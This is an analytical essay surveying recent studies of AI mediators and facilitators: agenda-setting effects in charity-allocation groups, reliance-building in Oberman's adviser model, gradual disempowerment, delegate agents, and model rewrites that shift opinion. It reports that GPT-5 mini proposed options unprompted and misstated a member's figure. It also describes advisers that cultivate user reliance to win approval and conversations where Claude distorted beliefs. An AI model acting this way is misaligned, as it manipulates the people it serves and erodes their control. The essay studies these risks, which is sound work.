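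In another conversation, GPT-5 mini went further by opening with three possible splits, labelled A, B and C, before any member had proposed one. The first member to answer chose B. Later the model averaged the members' numbers into a "combined proposal". It counted one member as wanting 40 per cent for a rainforest charity, although that member had already clarified that the figure was 20. This mistake raised the charity's share of the proposal from 14 to 21 per cent. Time ran out four seconds later, so it may not have affected anyone's final answer. The researchers chose these conversations as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often such things happened. But offering the first set of options is plainly agenda power, and the model had no instruction to do it.

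Anchoring is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. The larger drop for the women's charity came with the principles-based facilitator, which mostly asked questions, although it sometimes repeated members' ideas. Anchoring also doesn't explain why the charity's average share fell rather than rose, since outlying proposals can be high or low. The share would fall only if low proposals were more common or the facilitator repeated them more.

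Parisi and colleagues also point out that facilitators moved allocations most for the charities on which unfacilitated participants differed most. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would chance. When people's answers vary widely, averages from two sets of groups tend to differ more, even if the facilitator has no effect.

### How firm is the finding?

The researchers designed the experiment to measure agreement, and they describe the analysis of individual charities as exploratory. With nine charities and two styles, they had 18 chances to find a difference, but luck alone is still an unlikely explanation for this one. They report a p-value below 0.001, and if facilitators had no effect on any charity, the chance of at least one result that extreme in 18 comparisons would be under 2 per cent.

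Two other problems are harder to dismiss. The statistical test assumes that observations are independent, but three people who have just settled on a split together don't give independent answers. If the test counted them separately, it overstated the certainty of the result. The comparison also uses only final allocations, and each group discussed each charity only once, which leaves about 75 groups per condition. Some of the gap could have existed before the discussion, if the groups that discussed the women's charity with a facilitator already happened to like it less. Random assignment makes a large imbalance unlikely. The researchers recorded everyone's first allocation, so they could check for an imbalance by comparing how much the allocations changed.

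The first study is also weak because it had no groups without a facilitator. Parisi and colleagues report that Gemini raised an animal welfare charity's share compared with such groups, so they must be using groups from the second study, which recruited different people.

The setting probably made steering easier. Members had five minutes, no personal stake in any charity and a reason to agree on something, so it made sense to adopt whichever number was already on the screen. A councillor whose ward would lose money has more reason to resist. But councils also face deadlines, and the researchers chose five minutes because many workplace meetings and committee votes are as hurried and rarely have a professional facilitator.

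For the same reason, they included no human facilitator. A person who restated the same proposals might have shifted just as much money. The experiment compares AI facilitation only with no facilitation, so it can't show whether AI steers groups more than a human facilitator would.

### A facilitator that helped groups find the right answer

Facilitators can also change decisions for the better. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring task with a correct answer. Each member saw six facts about each of three candidates, four that everyone saw and two that were private, so the group together held ten facts about each candidate. The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's own information pointed to a different person. Groups could work out the answer only by sharing their private facts,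 which groups often fail to do because they keep discussing the facts everyone already has.

After each new message, a model scored how useful three kinds of intervention would be: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's advocate's objection to an emerging agreement. If the best score was above 70 out of 100, the system wrote and sent that intervention. In some groups everyone saw it, while in others each member had a private facilitator. The model had no access to the candidates' ratings or the right answer.

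Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (33 per cent) unanimously chose the right candidate. With either kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 did (57 per cent). The gain is large, but its true size is uncertain because there were so few groups. As in the charity experiment, members' shares of the conversation were no more equal with a facilitator than without one.

Part of the improvement may reflect more agreement rather than better judgement. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, so a two-to-one vote for that candidate counted as a failure. Facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously, and the facilitator may have helped some groups win over a last dissenter. Groups with a shared facilitator also mentioned more of the private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7, which is a better sign that they were pooling what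 they knew. With private facilitators, the increase was smaller and could be due to chance.

Participants preferred the shared facilitator, and some disliked that the private one sent different messages to different people. Private messages also matter for agenda power, because members can't correct a misleading summary that only one of them has seen.

Córdova and colleagues did not test a human facilitator either. They cite an earlier experiment in which Alsobay and colleagues found no significant difference between an AI facilitator and an ordinary participant acting as facilitator. How AI compares with a trained facilitator is still an open question.

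### Preparing people before they talk

An AI can also help before the discussion begins. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked with a chatbot that asked them what they believed, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video. In groups of three, participants then discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting.

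The chatbot groups had better discussions, as measured by an index of justified arguments, respect for counterarguments and attempts at agreement. About 62 per cent of them scored above the median for groups that had watched the video. Written reflection had no detectable effect. The chatbot's benefit came almost entirely from groups whose members had disagreed at the start.

Gemma 4 served as both chatbot and judge, so it might have given higher scores to a way of arguing that it had encouraged as the chatbot. The researchers checked a sample of its scores against human judgements and another model's scores, which reduces this concern but doesn't quite remove it.

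The chatbot did not seem to push opinion in any particular direction. From start to finish, people moved an average of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale after talking to the chatbot, 0.76 after written reflection and 0.79 after the video, and the direction did not differ between conditions. Chatbot users tended to change their answers earlier. About 30 per cent did so before the group met, compared with 17 per cent of those who watched the video, who then moved more during the discussion. Li and colleagues conclude that the chatbot does not systematically steer people. That seems right for these three policies, at least for large effects. They compared the direction of change as well as its size, which matters because people in different conditions could move the same average distance in opposite directions.

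### When the AI argues for the absent or the outnumbered

Some facilitators deliberately add a view the group is neglecting. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 Koreans into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The role descriptions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one, and juniors believed the seniors would decide their pay. Every group made one decision without AI and another with one of two AI systems. The first posted its own counterarguments at regular intervals. The second did the same, and also let the junior send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own ideas.

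With the first system, juniors rated the decision process 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 without AI. The second system was meant to protect them, but their rating fell to 2.9 and they felt less safe disagreeing. Several had expected their point to carry more weight if it came from the AI, then saw the seniors dismiss it. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Only 12 juniors used each system, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the interviews help explain why the second system disappointed them.

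Neither system gave juniors much power over the result. Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time, which is unsurprising when seniors outnumber the junior three to one. An AI that openly takes a side may be easier to discount than one that appears only to repeat what members have said. If so, the second kind would have more agenda power, although nobody in these experiments compared the two directly.

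Xia, Wang and colleagues, in *Consensus or Diversity?*, tried to counter group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to each other. Their "deliberative" AI compared a discussion about Dutch climate policy with profiles built from a survey of more than 12,000 people, picked a type of person whose view was missing, and argued for that view with evidence. A second, "supportive" AI summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. Most groups became more moderate with the deliberative AI, but with the supportive AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned.

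This result would matter a great deal if it held up, because most AI mediators summarise and find common ground. But the experiment involved only 16 students and included no discussions without AI, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The deliberative AI also steers the discussion by design, because it chooses which absent person to speak for. A group that opposes offshore wind farms might hear from a supporter worried about the climate or from one who wants cheaper electricity, and the choice could affect which arguments the group takes seriously.

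### Telling good influence from bad

Steering can improve a decision, as it did in the hiring task, which had a right answer. But there is no right answer to how much of a donation should go to women's rights.

The charity result has a possible innocent explanation. The principles-based facilitator kept asking people for their reasons, and some may have realised that their reasons for supporting the women's charity were weak. In one conversation without a facilitator, a participant called that charity "too vague" and asked what the money would pay for. The drop might reflect better thinking if the facilitator's questions led more people to the same doubt, but it would be much harder to defend if people simply moved towards a number on the screen.

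An experiment could help separate these explanations by having the software restate one randomly chosen member's proposal first. If the final split tended to follow that proposal, the facilitator's choice of what to repeat would be influencing the result. If the women's charity lost money whichever proposal came first, the members' reasons would be a more likely cause.

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose comparing an AI's influence with that of a process many people consider fair. They chose deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens answers questions, reads balanced briefings, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts and then answers the same questions again. People can accept this standard without agreeing on which way opinion should move, as long as they agree that the process is a good way to move it.

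The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls and had 4,088 people each chat with one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed the proposals and the rest talked about travel. Where the polls had moved opinion in favour of a proposal, the conversations about it tended to do so too. The travel conversations showed no such pattern, so the effect came from discussing the issue rather than from using a chatbot.

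However, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank in the deliberative polls but not after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this may be because models agree with users more readily than a political opponent would, but they did not test that explanation.

Everyone in this experiment talked to a model alone, so it can't show what happens when a facilitator picks out one member's proposal and repeats it to the others. Its main result is also a pattern across many proposals, so it could miss a model that pushes opinion the wrong way on a few, just as the agreement scores in the charity experiment missed the shift away from the women's fund. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large divergences one by one, especially any that would benefit the company behind the model. Such divergences are a real possibility because six of the 12 topics were about chatbots.

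The people who write the briefings and choose the experts for a deliberative poll also set its agenda. When a group with an AI facilitator reaches a different result from the poll, the AI isn't always at fault, since it might have raised a good argument that the briefing left out. Most local decisions also have no deliberative poll to compare against. A town could run one on a few questions to audit its facilitator, but running one for every budget line would be too expensive.

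The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. A town that tried several models and kept the one residents liked best would therefore learn little about which way that model shifted their opinions.

### How human mediators lead without authority

Human facilitators also influence the people they help. In *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators, most of them in the United States, who handle divorce, business, workplace and other disputes. A mediator can't impose a settlement, and the parties can reject anything she suggests. The researchers call her job "steering without agency", meaning that she guides people she has no power to compel.

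Mediators have many ways to affect which proposals the parties take seriously. Thirteen of the 21 described meeting each side privately, where they can ask awkward questions, such as whether someone could really afford the payment she is offering. Some repeat and summarise what each party has said, much as the AI facilitators did. Others redirect attention. When a lawyer seemed to want a fight, one business mediator concentrated on the client's chief executive and finance chief instead.

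Mediators disagree about how much to steer the parties. One divorce mediator thought that pressing for an agreement would be "overstepping". Another recalled a husband who wanted his wife "on the street", and pressed him until the couple reached what the mediator considered a fair deal. That mediator was deliberately steering the couple towards a personal idea of fairness, and many people would approve.

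These are mediators' own accounts of their work, mostly in disputes between two sides, and they don't measure how much outcomes changed. Still, they make it unreasonable to expect an AI facilitator to have no influence.

People can sometimes catch a human mediator taking sides. In a dispute between Central American and Armenian students at a school, a junior mediator joked in Spanish with the Central American students and then began telling students off. The Armenian students withdrew and the talks stalled. The members of a charity group had no comparable warning, because they discussed the women's fund only once, for five minutes, and a five-point drop shows up only in an average over dozens of groups.

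The mediators expected software to have a kind of authority that they lack. One said that she can't tell clients they are overestimating their chances in court, but that an AI could give them a probability. Sixteen of the 21 were interested in help of this kind. Another mediator said that when an AI suggested a settlement figure in one of her cases, the parties were free to ignore it, but it anchored the negotiation and held up progress.

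## Does a mediator's influence grow with use?

Most experiments with AI mediators cover a single session, but a town would use its mediator for one budget after another. A small influence in the first year would matter much more if it grew large by the fifth.

### A model of growing reliance

People can ignore any single piece of advice from an AI, but over time they may stop checking it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) examines this problem with the common belief that an AI is safe if it can only give advice. In the paper's example, a woman asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. A year later her goals haven't changed, but she follows every turn and couldn't reconstruct the route herself.

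The model describes her habit with a number e, the chance in any round that she does what the advice directs instead of what she would have done anyway. After each round, her reliance changes as follows:

new e = (1 − d) × e + n × (1 − e)

Here d is the share of her reliance that fades each round, and n is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance. Growth slows as e rises because she has less independence left to lose.

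Suppose she starts at zero, nothing fades and every message has n = 0.01. Her reliance is 1 per cent after one round, 1.99 per cent after two and about 14 per cent after 15, and she would eventually follow all of the advice. If reliance also fades at rate d, it levels off at n/(n + d), which is 50 per cent if d is 0.01 and 20 per cent if d is 0.04. The long-run forecast therefore depends heavily on n and d, which nobody seems to have measured for an AI mediator. A council that uses its mediator for one month a year might lose much of the habit in the other eleven.

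### When an adviser gains from building reliance

In the model, the adviser chooses its messages to win the user's approval. It can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a "cultivating" one, which builds reliance by being more flattering or engaging but is slightly less useful. By assumption, users who already rely on the adviser rate the same answer more highly, so a cultivating answer lowers approval now but raises it a little in every later round.

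In Oberman's worked case, the adviser loses 0.1 points of approval when it sends a cultivating message. If reliance starts at zero, the message raises it by 0.01, which adds 0.01 points to every later round. Each round counts 5 per cent less to the adviser than the one before. If the adviser sends the message in the first round of a 15-round session, the gains over the remaining 14 rounds add up to 0.097 points, just less than the loss. In a 16-round session they add up to 0.102 points, so sending the message produces a small net gain.

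The gain is tiny, though. Even in the 16-round session, only the first message is worth using to cultivate reliance, because a message in the second round again has just 14 rounds left. Reliance would reach 1 per cent. The growth becomes worrying in a relationship with no end date, where the same adviser would cultivate reliance for 64 rounds, until it reached about 47 per cent. An adviser that discounted the future by 1 per cent a round would continue until reliance reached about 90 per cent. Fading weakens the incentive to cultivate reliance. If reliance fades by 5 per cent a round, an adviser that discounts the future by 5 per cent a round never gains from cultivating it.

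Training that rewards approval could produce the same behaviour in a real AI, and there is some evidence that people approve of advice that takes over their decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated. Positive ratings were more common than average in conversations where Claude might have distorted the user's beliefs or taken over their moral judgments or personal decisions.

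They also tested a model of the kind developers use to score answers during training. On 360 prompts designed to tempt an AI into taking over, picking the answers this model scored highest did not much change how common such behaviour was. So approval may reward cultivation, but training doesn't necessarily pass the whole incentive on to the AI.

### What caps and resets achieve

In Oberman's model, a safety check at launch gives little protection because reliance is still low and no message can do much harm. Later messages also pass, because the test compares each message's effect with the current level of reliance, which rises over time.

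A cap is a limit on reliance that the mediator can't change, such as a council's rule that staff must prepare half of its budget lines without the mediator. A cap limits how much control the members can lose from then on, but the mediator may still gain from building reliance up to that limit. It also doesn't reverse earlier decisions, such as the sale of a library building because of a faulty summary.

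A reset returns reliance to a low level at fixed intervals. If the intervals are short enough, as in the 15-round session, the adviser has no reason to cultivate reliance. But a reset does not limit the adviser's influence within a session, which can be large if users start out trusting it or it wins their trust quickly. A reset also does not reverse earlier decisions.

Resets are also harder to carry out in practice than in the model. An organiser can easily erase the software's memory, but not a person's habit of relying on the software. A councillor who trusted last year's summary will probably trust this year's even if the software no longer has any record of her. Oberman allows for this by letting reliance restart above zero, but then the reset achieves less. Caps and resets also limit good advice along with bad and give up the benefits of continuity.

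### From one person to a council

The model has one adviser and one person, who either follows the advice or does what she would have done without it. It leaves out people who use the advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. Councillors often do this when they argue about a report.

Majority voting also weakens a mediator that few members rely on and strengthens one that most of them rely on. Suppose a mediator's draft needs three votes from five councillors, who vote for it if they follow the mediator and against it otherwise. If each councillor has a 14 per cent chance of following the mediator, independently of the others, the draft passes only about 2 per cent of the time. If that chance is 60 per cent, the draft passes 68 per cent of the time.

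Members who have all read the same summary probably don't decide independently. If the five always follow the mediator together or not at all, a 14 per cent chance for one member is a 14 per cent chance for the whole council. Members can do much more by checking for one another. Even at 60 per cent reliance, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of five independent members makes up her own mind and can warn the rest. To do this, she needs the original replies and colleagues who will listen. Checking may also fail because each member assumes that somebody else has read the replies.

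### How reasonable delegations could add up

People could also lose control without any adviser trying to gain influence over them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen to whole societies through many small handovers to AI. They claim that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting, and partly because these systems can't run without people's work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all withhold their cooperation. If AI replaces them, the government has less reason to keep them content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

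Their account of politics resembles the problem of the AI mediator. In it, politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and eventually what the law is. Reviewing the results requires more AI. The politicians still formally make the decisions, but neither they nor the voters have much effect on what is decided.

The town's council might first buy software to sort residents' replies, which saves weeks of work. With the replies already in the system, the software can easily draft the spending packages too. The council then needs fewer policy officers and doesn't replace two who retire. Each step is sensible and the councillors keep all their votes, but when one of them asks for a fourth package five years later, nobody on the staff knows how to cost it.

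One objection is that people would notice AI's growing influence and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the companies that gain from replacing people can spend the profits on influencing policy and public opinion, and that those who hold out will lose to competitors who don't. Another objection is that institutions keep one another in check. Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one institution steps in to help, it can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supports people whose jobs AI has taken, they come to rely on its payments when it no longer needs their taxes.

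The reply about competition is stronger for companies than for councils, because a firm that insists on slow human decisions may go out of business, while a town that does the same won't be taken over by a rival. Councils do face pressure to save money, which could also move them away from human decisions, though more slowly. The paper supports its argument with mechanisms and historical parallels rather than measurements, so it gives a reason to watch for this process but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

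Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that neither deferring to an AI nor losing a skill is always disempowering. Someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where she wants. In their view, people are disempowered when they end up with false beliefs, make judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their values. By that standard, a council that lets software sort its post is not disempowered until the sorting leads to an outcome its members would not have chosen.

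### What people do after weeks and months

Sharma and colleagues also provide the largest set of field data on deference to AI. They had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases, such as the AI confirming a delusion or making many of a person's decisions, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000 for each type of harm they measured. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those on society and culture, and less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

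To look for a trend, the study classified more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This also happened within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain the rise. But different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide. The study examines each conversation separately, so it can't show whether individual users deferred more the longer they used Claude.

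Studies that follow the same people over time show little sign that an AI's influence grows steadily with use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial in which 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or used none. Users of the flattering AI were almost as willing to seek advice from AI as from friends and family. The gap between their willingness to ask each was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among users of the neutral AI. This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks, so it looks more like a single jump than a gradual increase.

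*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes an earlier five-week trial in which one group reported more attachment to the AI, but neither group reported measurably more dependence on it. Five weeks is a short time, however, and people may be poor judges of their own dependence. By contrast, *Tailored to you* (2026) finds that how competent, useful and close an AI seems to people depends more on sustained exposure than on whether it adapts to them. If that is right, a mediator could gain trust over time without knowing anything about the individual members.

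Trusting an AI is different from following its advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people who often use AI in daily life are no more likely than others to ask for its help with a new task, but rely more on its advice once they have it. Frequent use may have made relying on AI a habit, or these people may use AI often because they already trusted it.

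People who use coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, can change how they check the agent's work as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Anthropic's Claude Code let it act without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. But The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in around 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. That works if the trouble is visible, as it often is when a program crashes, but readers of a summary usually can't see what it leaves out.

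No study seems to have followed the same groups through repeated decisions with an AI mediator and measured whether the mediator's influence on each decision grows. The evidence on individuals suggests that this influence is unlikely to grow rapidly over a few weeks, but it can't rule out slow growth over years.

### Skills that members stop using

Members may also become less able to deliberate without the mediator, even if they trust it no more than before. DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, takes up this concern in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, July 2026). The paper lists seven abilities that people build by deliberating and lose by not using them: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability (which includes tolerating conflict), collaboration, imagination and facilitation.

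Some tools strengthen an ability that people keep when the tool is taken away. People who train with an abacus, for example, can still do arithmetic without it. Other tools replace an ability, which then weakens. An AI that asks participants what they value before a meeting probably strengthens their abilities, while one that writes their contributions probably replaces them. The same software can have either effect, depending on how it is used. A summary that participants correct together gives them practice in making sense of a discussion, while one that arrives as a finished account of "what you said" does that work for them. One facilitator said that grouping ideas into themes "is the heart of the process".

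The framework is carefully argued, but most of its judgments about particular tools are predictions. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that few of the tools have had this kind of test and that the evidence on AI and mental skills is still developing. They cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people who had used AI for as little as ten minutes did worse at mathematics and reading comprehension once they lost access to it. The result suggests that people can quickly come to rely on a tool, but a drop straight after losing it may reflect lower effort rather than a lost skill.

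A more common problem may be that people never acquire the skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) finds that conversations with an AI corrected people's false beliefs but did not make them better at spotting new misinformation on their own. Similarly, a new councillor who has only read AI summaries may understand this year's budget well without learning how to work through a pile of replies.

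Human facilitators can have the same effect. Chwalisz and colleagues point out that a facilitator who does everything herself leaves the group no better at running its own meetings. They would like facilitators to withdraw gradually as a group learns to manage without them. An AI facilitator could also withdraw, but a vendor that charges for each meeting has little reason to build one that does.

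### Sending an AI to deliberate

Members who use a mediator still have to take part themselves, but *Habermolt* describes a public platform, built by researchers, on which AI agents deliberate for people who are absent. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views from one deliberation to the next. At intervals she sets, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes an opinion on her behalf. It also ranks the common positions that other agents have proposed and can propose one itself.

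The platform combines the rankings with the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does. If someone adds a statement, the software places it in the middle of every agent's ranking until the agents next update. The user can change her agent's memory, opinions and rankings at any time, and a weekly email shows her one of the agent's recent actions to review.

By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical in meaning) than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes on their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Most likely, the opinions partly reflected the underlying model instead of the users'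 views. But only 33 opinions came from interviews, and people who complete an interview may already hold more unusual views.

Users rarely correct their agents. Of 91 people who had submitted opinions through the platform's own agents, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Correcting an agent's memory affects only future deliberations, so users have to find and fix earlier mistakes one by one. With an average of about 15 opinions per agent, one wrong note could already have affected many of them. The platform's makers point out that this problem gets worse as the agent becomes more useful.

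The agents' collective statements did better in tests. Two AI judges compared the platform's winning statement in each of ten deliberations with one that a single model wrote from all the opinions. They rated the platform's statement as the better representation of individual users in 62 and 93 per cent of clear-cut comparisons. However, the judges worked from the agents' notes and opinions, so they would have missed any errors in that material. The platform's statements were also vague. They scored 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale of how directly a policymaker could act on them, while statements from a single model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

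An agent that deliberates for a user does much more than a mediator. A councillor who reads a poor summary can still object to it in the meeting, but a user whose agent misstates her view may not know the meeting took place. If all the members send agents, they also can no longer check for errors on one another's behalf.

### How AI mediators compare with human staffs

Human staffs gained power under certain conditions, and AI mediators meet some of them better than any clerk:

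| Condition | How far AI mediators meet it |
|---|---|
| Members can't easily check the work | Fully, where members see only a summary of thousands of replies |
| Members are overloaded or undecided | Often, since overload is the usual reason for buying the tool |
| Staff control the draft | Fully for drafting systems, partly for tools that only sort |
| Staff remember what members don't | Rarely so far, except in systems with a lasting memory |
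| Rivals are weak | Only if the organiser has no second tool and no analysts |

The Council Secretariat also had an advantage because it alone knew what each government would privately accept. A system that collects private opinions and critiques has the same advantage, and can have it with thousands of people at once. If people assume that software is neutral, the system doesn't need years of discreet service to win their confidence.

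Most AI mediators lack the memory of a good clerk, who knows the council's history as well as this year's replies. Organisers will want to add this memory because it improves a mediator's summaries. But long service increased the power of human staffs less than the classic theories predicted, so lasting memory may add less to a mediator's power than control over information does.

A clerk can also use her position deliberately, for example by holding back a paper until the last minute or giving way on small matters to win a large one. A summarising tool with no goal does not plan this way, so its influence is less likely to build into lasting control.

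### What works against accumulation

AI mediators are easier to replace than experienced staff, which gives the groups that use them some protection. A council that has kept its residents' replies can run them through a different model the same day, while a new clerk takes years to learn the job. This protection weakens if the vendor holds the data, or if the council has lost the people who could judge which of two summaries is better. Chwalisz and colleagues add that many tools depend on models from the same few companies, so a council that switches tools may end up with much the same model. On *Habermolt*, the agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions as similar to one another as those written by the platform's own agents.

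If a group ran two mediators side by side, members could at least see where a summary depended on a judgment call. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested how people used advice from panels of three or five AIs on tasks such as predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. When the AIs disagreed, people relied less on the majority, but their decisions did not necessarily become more accurate. Competing mediators can therefore reduce reliance without improving the result, unless members respond to the disagreement by reading the original replies.

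Some resets are unplanned. A vendor's update may change the software's bias, which interrupts any steady push in one direction. Elections replace councillors who have grown used to the mediator with others who haven't, although the newcomers also know less and may need it more.

Visible mistakes probably limit reliance most directly. In the ratings that Sharma and colleagues examined, conversations in which people showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgment, often with regret, got far fewer positive ratings than average. Conversations in which people had apparently come to believe something false got more than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Similarly, a councillor who finds a wrong figure in a summary will trust the next summary less, but she won't lose trust over omitted library requests she never knew about.

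## Who holds the power: the model, its maker or the organiser?

If a councillor finds out that the summary left out the library requests, she will want to know who was responsible, but any of four causes could have produced the same four pages. The model may tend to drop topics that few people raise. The company that built the tool may have set it to keep every summary short. The officer who ran the consultation may have asked for the main points on roads and youth services. Or residents who wanted better roads may have learned to write replies that the software picks up.

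To find the cause, the town would have to change one thing at a time and run the same 4,000 replies again.

| Possible holder of power | Means | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Tendencies it learned in training | The same lean appears for many organisers, even with neutral instructions |
| The company that trains or runs it | Training, built-in instructions, updates | The lean changes when the company changes something and the organiser doesn't |
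| The organiser | The question, the invitations, the instructions, the choice of tool | Organisers using the same software get results that follow their own instructions |
| Members | Replies written to influence the software | Removing a few people's replies changes the result far more than removing anyone else's |

A tendency that nobody chose can still steer a group. It is odd to say that the model holds power over the council if an officer can remove the tendency with a line of instructions, but less odd if nobody knows the tendency exists.

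### What happens to an opinion when a model rewrites it

The clearest evidence of learned tendencies comes from *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave nine language models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) short texts that people had written on 13 contested topics, such as gun control, nuclear energy and feminism. The models either turned an argument into a social media post or improved an existing post, as a LinkedIn feature did for more than two years. The models were told to keep the user's voice and meaning. The researchers used software to score each text before and after the rewrite, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

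The rewrites shifted the opinions in largely similar directions across model families. One Gemma model made posts measurably more favourable on every topic in the test on improving posts except atheism, where it made them less favourable. Those topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the shift may reflect a general tendency to make posts more positive rather than a political slant. No human readers checked the scores, and the scoring software classified about 87 to 90 per cent of the human texts correctly.

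The opinions models gave when asked were a poor predictor of their edits. The correlation between the models' stated views and the direction of their edits was 0.41, which accounts for only about a sixth of the variation. The models stated favourable views of atheism, for example, but tended to make other people's posts less favourable to it.

As a check on their method, the researchers also put various ideological viewpoints at the start of the instructions. The more conservative the viewpoint, the weaker the lean in favour of abortion became, until it reversed. So whoever writes the instructions can override a lean that the model learned, if they know about it.

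### An extra neighbour for everyone

A small shift in each message could become a larger one as people respond to each other. Tsirtsis and colleagues study this by adding an AI to a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person repeatedly updates her opinion to a weighted average of her first view and the messages she receives:

new opinion = s × first opinion + (1 − s) × average message received

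Here s is her stubbornness. The AI moves each message a fraction p of the way towards a fixed point before delivering it. This has the same effect as giving everyone an extra, invisible neighbour whose opinion never changes.

Suppose everyone on a residents' panel starts at 0.5 on whether to fund the library. Each keeps a weight of 0.2 on her first view, and the AI pulls every message 10 per cent of the way towards 0.8. A message from someone at 0.5 therefore arrives as 0.53, a shift of 0.03. After one round, everybody is at 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524. The next messages start from there and arrive at about 0.552, which takes everybody to 0.541. The group stops moving when another round would change nothing:

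x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.08)

This gives x ≈ 0.59, so the group has moved nearly three times as far as a single message did. More generally, if everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the final shift is the shift in the first messages multiplied by

(1 − s) / (s + (1 − s) × p)

With s = 0.2 and p = 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. If people put half the weight on their first view, the multiplier falls to 0.9, so the group moves slightly less than a single message would move it. A panel that stopped after only two rounds would have moved by about 0.04, so the danger is greater in a channel that people use every day than in a single meeting.

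The researchers also ran simulations on the real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using invented opinions and having the AI edit only some people's posts. The long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the AI's average effect on people's initial opinions. It was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

Nobody has measured this amplification among real people. In the model, readers take every altered message at face value, but a real councillor who has known a colleague for ten years may realise that the software has made him sound keener than he is.

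### One guideline in Grok's instructions

Tsirtsis and colleagues also traced a bias to a particular decision by the platform X. Its "Explain this post" button uses the chatbot Grok to add context to other people's posts. X publishes its instructions to Grok for this task, so the researchers could reproduce the feature and remove one guideline at a time.

The researchers used 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, each from a different account. They asked Grok to explain each post five times, making three claims each time, for a total of 1,170 claims. Another model, GPT-5.4, then judged which side each claim supported. For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of the claims supported the post's position and 10 per cent opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4 per cent opposed it. The researchers estimated the gap in support at 24 percentage points, with a plausible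 range of 9 to 38.

Most of the gap came from the third of the four guidelines X gave Grok, which was to "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for unafraid of disapproval.) Adding this guideline to the other three widened the gap by about 20 points, and without it there was no statistically significant bias.

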